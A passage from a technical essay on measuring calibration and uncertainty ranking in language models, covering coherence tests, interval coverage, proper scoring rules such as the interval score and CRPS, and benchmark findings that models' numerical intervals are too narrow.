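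A stronger argument for selective answering is that one can change its threshold at any time. The three versions of TruthRL gave abstention a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, so the best thresholds would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, respectively. The models should therefore have answered very different numbers of questions, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. With Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, it was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

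### When probabilities contradict one another

Even perfectly calibrated confidences can break the laws of probability. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are right and it gives every response a confidence of 0.60. If it answers the same question twice, once with "Sydney" and once with "Canberra", its confidences add up to 1.2, although at most one answer can be right. Someone who paid 60 cents for a bet on each answer that pays $1 if it is right would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that is certain to lose money a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if they rule one out.

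*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) presents a set of coherence tests called CoherenceBench and applies it to an open reasoning model from the Qwen family. In one test, the model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence each time. Its confidences in the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by an average of 5.1. Confidence measured by agreement among samples always passes this test, because the shares of samples giving each answer add up to 1 by definition.

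Another test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The researchers also asked the second step alone, giving the director's name, and reasoned that the model should be at least as confident in answering this easier question. When they measured confidence by agreement among samples, it was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. When they used the model's stated confidence, it was lower in 4.9% of cases, mainly because the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 1.

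The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because learning the director's name can reasonably lower a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the director is a particular woman and certain that she was born in Chile, so it is at least 90% sure of "Chile". If the prompt then names a different director, whose birthplace the model is unsure of, its confidence should fall. Naming the director makes the question easier for someone who knows the facts, but here it also corrects the mistake that had made the model confident.

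None of the numbers in the experiment were well calibrated, so it also doesn't show that well-calibrated numbers are incoherent in practice. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.25 for agreement. The paper includes an exception to its abstract's claim that reducing calibration error leaves the violations unchanged. Asking a small Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and the mismatch between its confidence in whole questions and in their parts by 41%.

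Contradictions between a model's probability estimates matter when a calculation combines related probabilities, as in betting on several outcomes, working out an expected value over them or estimating the chance that every step of a plan succeeds. Dividing the confidences in rival answers by their total makes them add up to 1, but it doesn't make the probabilities of a plan's steps consistent with the probability of the whole plan. Contradictions don't affect uses that take one answer per question and depend only on how often such answers are right, such as choosing answers to check, withholding the least confident ones or comparing one answer's confidence with a cost threshold.

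Rewording a question can also change how answers rank. When Matta and colleagues rephrased a question, agreement among samples changed by an average of 0.163, which is enough to reorder answers with similar confidence.

*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of this work, trained a model with a penalty whenever its probabilities allowed a Dutch book. It reports that this made the model's probabilities more coherent than training with the Brier score did, including on material unlike the training examples. But coherent probabilities can still be wrong. If a model gives "Sydney" 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.1 as the capital of Australia, its probabilities are coherent, but anyone who bets on Sydney at those odds will lose money.

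## Measuring calibration and ranking for numerical estimates

Answers to a question such as "How long is the Danube?" can be wrong by different amounts. The river is about 2,850 kilometres long, so an estimate of 2,800 is wrong but far better than 1,500. An evaluator could count every estimate within some margin as right, as Michael and colleagues did with ages at death. But with a single margin of 5%, an estimate that is 6% off counts the same as one that is off by a factor of ten.

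Researchers usually ask forecasters to express their uncertainty about the quantity itself in one of three formats. An interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting test for language models, uses 90% intervals. A set of quantiles gives more detail. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the quantity has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for 23 quantiles (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). A full distribution, the most detailed format, gives a probability for every possible range. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose a type of distribution and its parameters for quantities such as average salaries and cholesterol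 levels.

A full distribution determines its quantiles, which give the endpoints of an interval. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6.08 has a 5% quantile of 20 and a 95% quantile of 40, so its central 90% interval runs from 20 to 40. Recovering the distribution from the interval requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, because many distributions have the same 90% interval.

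### Coverage

For intervals, the simplest test of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If *l* and *u* are the ends of an interval and *y* is the true value, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A calibrated model's 90% intervals have 90% coverage in the long run. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow for the stated confidence, so the model is overconfident.

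On a test of *N* questions, coverage has a sampling error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the true long-run coverage. With 100 questions and a *p* of 0.9, this is 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so the measured coverage of a calibrated model's 90% intervals would usually fall between 84% and 96%. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, calculated how many predictions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given shortfall. About 200 are enough to detect a coverage of 90% when the target is 95%, but detecting a shortfall of one point takes more than 2,000.

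Language models' intervals often contain the true value so much less often than they should that smaller tests can detect the shortfall. In *QuantSightBench*, the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), no model's 95% intervals contained it more than 44% of the time.

A model can get good coverage with useless intervals. Suppose it has to give 90% intervals for 100 positive quantities. If it answers "between zero and a trillion trillion" for 90 of them, and gives intervals so narrow that they are sure to miss for the other ten, its coverage is exactly 90%. Evaluators therefore also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. Sharpness isn't enough on its own either, because a model can maximize it by giving zero-width intervals, even if they all miss the true values.

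Combining coverage and interval width into one score doesn't always help. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared a range of calibration measures on 26 datasets in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*. One of the two measures they found most dependable, the coverage width-based criterion, multiplies the average width by a heavy penalty if coverage is below the target. A model that gave only zero-width intervals would have almost no coverage, but its score would still be zero, the best possible result, because the penalty is multiplied by the width. The criterion may work well on intervals from ordinary methods, but it would be a poor choice for a model that could learn to exploit it.

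### Where the true values fall

Coverage also doesn't show whether the true values outside the intervals fall above or below them. If a model's estimates are generally too low, its 90% intervals may contain 90% of the true values while the other 10% all fall above the intervals. With a calibrated model, about 5% would fall below and 5% above.

Full distributions allow a more thorough check. For each question, one calculates the probability that the model's distribution gave to values at or below the true one. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform. With the normal distribution above and a true value of 38, the result is 0.91. If the model is calibrated, the results spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. With 100 questions, the number in each range typically differs from the expected ten by about three, due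 to chance.

Where the true values fall within a model's stated distributions helps to show what is wrong with its estimates. Suppose an overconfident model's errors follow a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it states. About 26% of the true values then fall in the lowest tenth of its distributions and another 26% in the highest tenth, while the middle two tenths together contain 10% instead of 20%. Its 90% intervals contain 59% of the true values. An underconfident model has too many true values in the middle, and a model whose estimates are too low has too many near the top.

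A model's distributions can be uninformative even when the true values fall perfectly evenly across their quantiles. For questions about the heights of adults, a model could always give the distribution of heights in the whole population. The true values would fall evenly across its quantiles, but the model would give the same estimate for a basketball player as for a jockey. This is the numerical counterpart of Model 2, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.50.

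Opposite calibration errors can also cancel out. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated predictions whose errors matched their stated standard deviations, then made the errors 25% larger in the half with smaller stated deviations and 20% smaller in the other half. The predictions looked almost perfectly calibrated as a whole, even though each half was clearly miscalibrated.

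Sorting the estimates into groups by stated spread reveals this problem. Within each group, one compares the root-mean-square of the stated standard deviations, *s*, with the root-mean-square error, *e*. The expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, averages the relative difference over *B* groups:

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|s_b - e_b|}{s_b}$$

In the simulated example, the relative differences in the two halves are 0.25 and 0.20, so the ENCE is 0.225. ENCE was the other measure that Wibbeke and colleagues found most dependable. Like ECE, it is unreliable when the groups are small.

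Measuring coverage within groups based on the true values can be misleading. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) found that the intervals of three leading weather models had worse coverage when the weather turned out to be extreme than they had overall. This matters to anyone preparing for a heat wave, but a calibrated model would show some of the same effect, because days with surprisingly high temperatures include many of the days when the temperature was above the forecast interval. If one kept only the days when the temperature exceeded the forecast's 95% quantile, an interval ending there would have zero coverage for any model.

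### Scoring an interval

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses in a way that a model can't improve by misstating its beliefs. For a central interval with a stated chance 1 − *α* of containing the true value, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times
\begin{cases} l-y & \text{if } y<l\\ 0 & \text{if } l\le y\le u\\ y-u & \text{if } y>u \end{cases}$$

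The interval score is the width of the interval plus 2/*α* times the distance by which it missed the true value, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. If the interval is 20 to 40 and the true value is 45, the score is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The wider interval 10 to 60 contains the true value, so it scores 50. If the true value were 30, the narrow interval would score 20 and the wide one would still score 50. When the true value is above 40, the narrow interval scores better only if it misses by less than 1.5.

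The multiplier 2/*α* makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a model raises the upper end of its interval by a small amount *δ*. The width costs *δ* more every time. In return, the penalty falls by (2/*α*)*δ* whenever the true value is above the interval. On average the change pays if

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\delta\,\Pr(y>u) > \delta \iff \Pr(y>u) > \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The interval score penalizes both width and misses, and is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score for right and wrong answers. For a 90% interval, raising the upper end improves the expected score as long as the model assigns more than a 5% chance to the true value being higher. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval runs from the model's 5% quantile to its 95% quantile. A mixture of huge and tiny intervals scores very badly, because the huge ones are penalized for their width and the tiny ones for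 their misses.

The penalty for a miss increases with the confidence level. At 99%, the multiplier is 200, so a few bad misses can dominate the average over a test.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used the interval score to test language models on questions that call for rough calculation, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models answered in powers of ten, and the reference answer here is 13, or 10¹³ pennies. A 90% interval of 10 to 12 would score 22, which is its width of 2 plus a penalty of 20 × 1 for missing the answer by 1. An interval of 9 to 14 contains the answer, so it would score only its width, 5.

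### Scoring quantiles and distributions

The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores one quantile at a time. If *q* is the stated quantile at level *τ*, the loss is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q \end{cases}$$

For an estimated 95% quantile of 40, a true value of 45 gives a loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, while a true value of 35 gives a loss of only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A true value above the 95% quantile should be rare, so the loss is 19 times as large as for one the same distance below. For the median, where *τ* is 0.5, the loss is half the distance in either direction.

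The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/*α*. In the example with a true value of 45, the 5% quantile of 20 has a loss of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, and the 95% quantile of 40 has a loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. The losses add up to 6, and multiplying by 20 gives the 120 calculated earlier.

Bracher and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score for scoring several intervals together, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted it. It multiplies each interval score by *α*/2, adds these together with half the distance between the predicted median and the true value, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. For example, with a median of 30, a single 90% interval of 20 to 40 and a true value of 45, the interval score is 120 and the weighted score is (0.5 × 15 + 0.05 × 120)/1.5 = 9.

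With more and more evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which scores a full distribution. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the distribution gives to values up to *x*. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-[x\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx$$

For any threshold *x*, *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most *x*, and the squared term is the Brier score of that forecast. The CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold. It therefore depends on all the quantiles, while the interval score depends on only two, as *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) notes.

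Suppose a distribution gives equal chances to 20 and 40, and the true value is 45. For thresholds between 20 and 40, *F* is 0.5 and the true value is higher, so the squared difference is 0.25 over a length of 20, which contributes 5. Between 40 and 45, *F* is 1, so the squared difference is 1 over a length of 5, which contributes another 5. The difference is 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS is 10.

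A second formula, which appears in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020), gives the same result more quickly. It takes the average distance between the true value and a random draw from the distribution, and subtracts half the average distance between two random draws:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

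In the example, a draw is either 25 or 5 away from the true value, which averages to 15. Two draws differ by 20 half the time, so the average distance between them is 10. The CRPS subtracts half of that distance, giving 15 − 5 = 10. If a model gives a single number with no uncertainty, the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. A single estimate of 30 would have scored 15 here. If the true value had been 30, that estimate would have scored 0 and the spread-out distribution would have scored 5.

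### What a poor score can mean

The interval score, pinball loss and CRPS all depend both on how close the estimates are to the truth and on how well the stated uncertainty fits the errors, so a poor score doesn't by itself show miscalibration. The next table gives the long-run average scores of three imaginary estimators whose errors and stated distributions are both normal.

| Estimator | Actual standard deviation of errors | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval score (90%) | CRPS |
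|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated | 10 | 10 | 90% | 41.3 | 5.6 |
| Accurate, overconfident | 10 | 5 | 59% | 62.7 | 6.1 |
| Inaccurate, calibrated | 20 | 20 | 90% | 82.5 | 11.3 |

The inaccurate estimator has the worst scores even though it is perfectly calibrated. The overconfident one scores much better on both measures because its estimates are closer to the truth.

The table also shows that the CRPS barely responds to a serious calibration problem. Halving the stated standard deviation cuts coverage from 90% to 59% but raises the CRPS by only 8%. The interval score rises by 52%, because it depends on the tails, where overconfidence does the most damage. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can penalize extreme misses too lightly.

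Asch and colleagues, for example, adjusted the width of weather models' forecast intervals according to recent misses. This brought coverage close to the target almost everywhere but hardly changed the CRPS. The CRPS alone would therefore have given little sign that the original intervals were generally too narrow.

*OpenEstimate* defines calibration as true values falling in each stated quantile with the right frequency, but measures it by CRPS. It divides the model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate based on five random records from the dataset. A ratio of 2 could mean bad calibration, but the CRPSs of the two calibrated estimators in the table also differ by a factor of two. The ratio is a reasonable summary of the distributions' overall quality, but determining whether they are calibrated would require checking coverage or quantiles directly.

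Splitting a score into parts helps somewhat. Bracher and colleagues divide the weighted interval score into the width of the intervals and the penalties for misses, which they take to represent sharpness and calibration. But larger errors lead to larger penalties even when calibration is perfect. For example, the penalty part of the interval score averages 8.4 and 16.7 for the two calibrated estimators in the table. The quantile score can be split more cleanly. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that it can be divided into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, the same three parts as the Brier score.

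Proper scores can also rank the same two forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. The true value is 190, far above both means. The second forecast has the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred, and the first forecast does better on it because its wider distribution made 190 slightly less improbable. The second forecast would have been more useful for planning hospital beds. The logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly wrong forecast would do serious harm.

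### Ranking estimates by their spread

A good ranking of numerical estimates puts those with the smallest errors first. The usual measure is the rank correlation between the stated spread and the actual error. The spread can be the width of the interval or the standard deviation of the distribution, and the error is the distance between the true value and the model's central estimate.

To calculate Spearman's version, one ranks the estimates from smallest to largest spread, ranks them again from smallest to largest error, and takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each estimate. If there are no ties,

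$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with five estimates:

| Estimate | Stated spread | Error | Rank by spread | Rank by error | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
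| E | 10 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

If the model had made every spread ten times smaller, its coverage would have fallen sharply, but the correlation would still be 0.70 because, like AUROC, it depends only on order. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the correlation for this reason in simulations of atoms, to measure how informative the uncertainty is regardless of its size. If a model gives every estimate the same spread, there is no order to compare and the correlation is undefined.

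A model can rank its estimates correctly by uncertainty and still get the relative sizes of those uncertainties wrong. Suppose its estimates fall into three groups with stated standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4, while the actual standard deviations of the errors are 1, 4 and 16. The groups are in the right order, but no single multiplier can correct the stated values, because the first group needs no correction and the last needs a factor of four. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river flow forecasts, tests for this by plotting the logarithm of the actual spread of errors against the logarithm of the stated spread and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 means the actual spread grows in proportion to the stated spread. In the example the slope is 2, so the actual spread grows faster than the stated spread.

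### Large quantities

Interval width and error can be highly correlated just because the quantities differ in size. An estimate of a country's population is likely to have both a wider interval and a larger absolute error than an estimate of a village's population. The correlation can therefore be high even if a model gives every estimate the same margin of 20% either way.

| Estimate | Stated margin | Error | Error as a share of the estimate |
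|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 250 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 5% |

The margins and the errors are in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though a margin of 20% on every estimate gives no information about which estimates are more reliable. Dividing both columns by the estimate makes all the margins equal, so they no longer rank the estimates.

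For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to measure spread and error with logarithms. The spread is the logarithm of the upper end divided by the lower end, and the error is the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true value. An interval from 20 to 40 is then as wide as one from 2,000 to 4,000, since both span a factor of two. Epstein and colleagues use powers of ten, which already have this effect. Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as temperatures in Celsius or changes in profit. For those, one can compare estimates of the same kind of quantity, or divide the spread and the error by a typical amount of variation in that quantity.

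Average scores have the same problem, because the interval score and the CRPS are in the units of the quantity. If a test includes one question about a national budget and 99 about people's ages, the budget question determines the average. Renda and colleagues remove the units by dividing by a baseline, but they divide one average by another, so the questions with the largest numbers in each dataset can still dominate.

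### Why an ideal estimator scores well below 1

Even with a suitable scale, a correlation near 1 is unrealistic. A wide interval means that a large error is likely, but the estimate may still be close. To get a correlation of 1, a model would have to predict how far off each of its estimates was.

Suppose two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. One error has twice the standard deviation of the other, and the model's uncertainty estimates correctly reflect this. How often does the less certain estimate have the larger absolute error?

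Write the errors as *σU* and 2*σV*, where *U* and *V* are independent standard normal variables. The less certain estimate has the larger error when 2|*V*| is greater than |*U*|, or in other words when |*U*|/|*V*| is less than 2. Now plot |*V*| on the horizontal axis and |*U*| on the vertical axis. The ratio |*U*|/|*V*| is the tangent of the angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the point. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so every angle from 0° to 90° is equally likely. The ratio is less than 2 when the angle is less than arctan 2, which is 63.4°. The probability is therefore 63.4/90, or

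$$\Pr\bigl(2|V|>|U|\bigr) = \frac{\arctan 2}{\pi/2} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.705$$

The less certain estimate has the larger error only about 70% of the time, even though the model knows its own uncertainty perfectly. By the same argument, if one standard deviation is *r* times the other, this probability is (2/π) arctan *r*. It is 63% for a ratio of 1.5, 80% for 3 and 94% for 10.

The highest correlation to expect depends on how much the standard deviations vary. Rasmussen and colleagues drew random errors from normal distributions with steadily increasing standard deviations, so that the stated uncertainty was correct by construction, and found a rank correlation of 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only a range in which the largest standard deviation was three times the smallest, which is typical of their chemical data. In a similar test by Pernot with a fivefold range, it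 was 0.49.

Without a reference point, researchers have interpreted similar correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one chemistry study that reported correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful guide to error. Another reported 0.52 and advised against treating a ranking by uncertainty as a good approximation of a ranking by error.

They calculate the reference from the model's own statements. They draw a random error from the distribution stated for each estimate, then compute the rank correlation between the stated spreads and these simulated errors. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives the average correlation the model would have if its stated uncertainties were correct, and how much that correlation varies by chance.

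One test of the method used a model that predicts how readily molecules dissolve in oil rather than water. On 5,000 test molecules, the version with the most training data had a correlation of 0.14. This is low, but the model's stated spreads implied a correlation of only 0.21 in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model therefore reached about two-thirds of the simulated value, and the shortfall was too large to be chance. Its average calibration was nearly perfect, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the problem.

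If a model gives nearly the same spread to every estimate, the reference is close to zero, so the model can match it without ranking its estimates well. The reference depends on the relative sizes of the spreads as well as their order. Squaring every spread, for example, leaves the actual correlation unchanged but raises the reference, because the simulated errors then differ more in size. Comparing two models' rankings is safer if both answer the same questions and the actual correlations are compared too.

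When the ceiling on the correlation is low, a test also needs many questions. With 100 questions, a model whose spreads are unrelated to its errors will have a correlation that varies by about 0.1 either way around zero. If the ceiling is 0.31, a model that reaches half of it can't be reliably distinguished from one whose spreads are unrelated to its errors.

Averaging makes the order easier to see. When Rasmussen and colleagues took the mean of 100 simulated errors at each level of spread instead of a single error, the rank correlation between spread and error rose from about 0.55 to 0.99. With enough questions, one can also group real estimates by stated spread and check whether the average error rises from group to group.

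Another option is to discard the estimates with the widest spreads step by step and plot the average error of those that remain, much like an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve should fall steadily if wide spreads go with large errors. Researchers often compare it with the curve they would get by discarding the estimates with the largest actual errors first. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, Pernot (2022) argues for replacing that impossible standard with a curve based on errors drawn at random from the stated uncertainties, which is the same idea as the simulated correlation.

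## How well language models' intervals perform and how they are corrected

Researchers have found that language models' intervals are too narrow when the models estimate quantities from memory, make forecasts or calculate statistics from data, but how far coverage falls below the stated level varies widely.

The pennies question in the previous section comes from FermiEval, a test that Epstein and colleagues published in October 2025. They took 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and kept half for testing. Three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok) had to give intervals with whole powers of ten as endpoints. Their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Three open models were overconfident too.

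Newer and larger models did worse on a different kind of question. For *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, published in April 2026, Hobor and colleagues at the University of Zagreb wrote 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that models couldn't recall a published figure. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave 95% intervals, and coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. Part of that difference comes from Haiku's less accurate estimates. Its median error was about 90% of the true value, compared with about 23% for Opus, so it would have needed much wider intervals to reach the same coverage.

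Forecasts of numbers in the news had better coverage. For *QuantSightBench*, also from April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko collected 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. Eleven models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models had more than 80% coverage when the true value was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000.

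Two other studies suggest that the problem remains in newer models and when models have data to work from. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained the actual result between 46% and 54% of the time. *CausalDS* (2026) gave models datasets and asked for 95% intervals around the effect of one variable on another. Every model fell short of 95%, and GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time. The models produced these intervals by statistical analysis, so the shortfall could come from a poor choice of method or from a poor sense of their own uncertainty. The test was also small, with 7 questions per run in one version and 34 in the other.

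| Study | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |
| *QuantSightBench* | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46% to 54% |

The models can't be ranked from this table because their questions differ too much. A model that looks up the latest silver figures has an easier task than one that estimates a personality statistic from memory.

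### Asking for a higher level

A model should give a wider interval when asked for 99% confidence than when asked for 90%. In FermiEval, the confidence level requested hardly affected how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer. They did so 63% of the time at 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The interval scores of the other two models support the same conclusion. If a model gave identical intervals at 90% and 99%, its penalties for misses would be ten times as large at 99%, because the multiplier is larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score rose from 31.0 to 321.9 and Grok's from 28.9 to 318.6, both more than tenfold. Unless their 99% intervals were over ten times as wide as their 90% ones, these models missed by a larger average distance at 99% than at 90%.

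In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of confidence levels. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini about 6,900 questions with numerical answers and asked for intervals at five levels from 60% to 95%. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage.

| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company finance | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
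| Medicine | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| General knowledge, with reasoning | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

When coverage changes this little with the requested confidence level, the choice of level determines whether the model looks overconfident. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini appears perfectly calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. On general knowledge questions with step-by-step reasoning, it is underconfident at 60%, since 81% of its intervals contain the answer.

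The prompt may have contributed to the flat results. It explained the lower end of the interval as a number with only a small chance of being too high, but the formula printed for that chance gives 52.5% at the 95% level instead of the correct 2.5%. If the models received the wrong figure, it contradicted the rest of the instructions. However, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was also flat in FermiEval, whose prompt had no such line.

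Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested level and the length of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the answers ranged from single digits to trillions. With such a range, the correlation would be near zero even if a higher requested level doubled the length of every interval.

Newer models give wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not wide enough. This was true of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro when Qin and Andriushchenko asked them for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. Leaving the level out of the prompt made the intervals worse. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt asked for 90% and 68.2% when it gave no level, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%.

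### Does a model see only part of its own distribution?

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the flat coverage. They suppose that a model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution *F* for the answer, but that the model bases each response on only a slice of *F*, which it treats as the whole distribution. The slice contains a share *β* of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between responses.

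Suppose the slice starts at the point where *F* has reached a value *I*, and the model is asked for an interval with confidence 1 − *α*. It leaves out a share *α*/2 of the slice at each end. Since the slice contains only *β* of the full probability, the lower end *L* and the upper end *U* satisfy

$$F(L) = I + \beta\,\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad F(U) = I + \beta\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the probability that the full distribution assigns to the interval:

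$$F(U) - F(L) = \beta(1-\alpha)$$

(The paper's appendix gives this as (1 − *α*)/*β*, which doesn't follow from its own definitions and can exceed 1.) If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage is therefore *β*(1 − *α*). As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches only *β*.

A simpler explanation is that the model gives much the same interval whatever level is requested, so coverage would be constant. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's results with the best fit of each explanation.

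| Requested level | Observed coverage | Slice with *β* = 0.65 | Level ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With 500 questions, each observed figure has a sampling error of about 0.02, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing confidence levels that are further apart can, because if the slice hypothesis is right, coverage at 60% should be only 60/95, or 63%, of coverage at 95%.

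Bahaj and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4o-mini, at the 95% and 60% levels. Based on its coverage at 95%, the slice hypothesis predicts that its 60% intervals would have coverage of about 42% on general knowledge, 38% on medicine and 13% on company finance. The actual figures were 69%, 60% and 17%. The results for general knowledge and medicine fit the explanation that the requested level has no effect on the intervals, while the result for company finance is about halfway between the two explanations' predictions. The hypothesis lets *β* differ from question to question, but this doesn't change its prediction, because average coverage would still be proportional to 1 − *α*. Unless the faulty prompt caused these results, the slice hypothesis in its exact form doesn't describe GPT-4o-mini.

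The hypothesis may fit newer models better. It implies a shortfall of (1 − *β*)(1 − *α*), which grows with the requested level, as the shortfall did for the three models in *QuantSightBench*. But a model that widens its intervals too little at higher levels would show the same pattern.

The broader idea that a model is more uncertain than it states has better support. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number, the power of ten, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. Intervals built from these probabilities covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the true answers at the three levels, far more than the stated intervals did. But at the 90% level their interval score was worse, at 33.3 compared with 27.9 for the stated intervals (lower is better). The paper describes adjusting the probabilities with a temperature fitted to the training questions, but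 says elsewhere that the method needs no such questions. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra spread came from the model and how much from the adjustment.

The slice hypothesis also suggests a remedy that doesn't require marked answers. One asks the model the same question many times, then takes the *α*/2 quantile of all the lower ends and the 1 − *α*/2 quantile of all the upper ends. Because the position of the slice is random, *F*(*L*) is spread evenly between *αβ*/2 and 1 − *β* + *αβ*/2. The *α*/2 quantile of those values is

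$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

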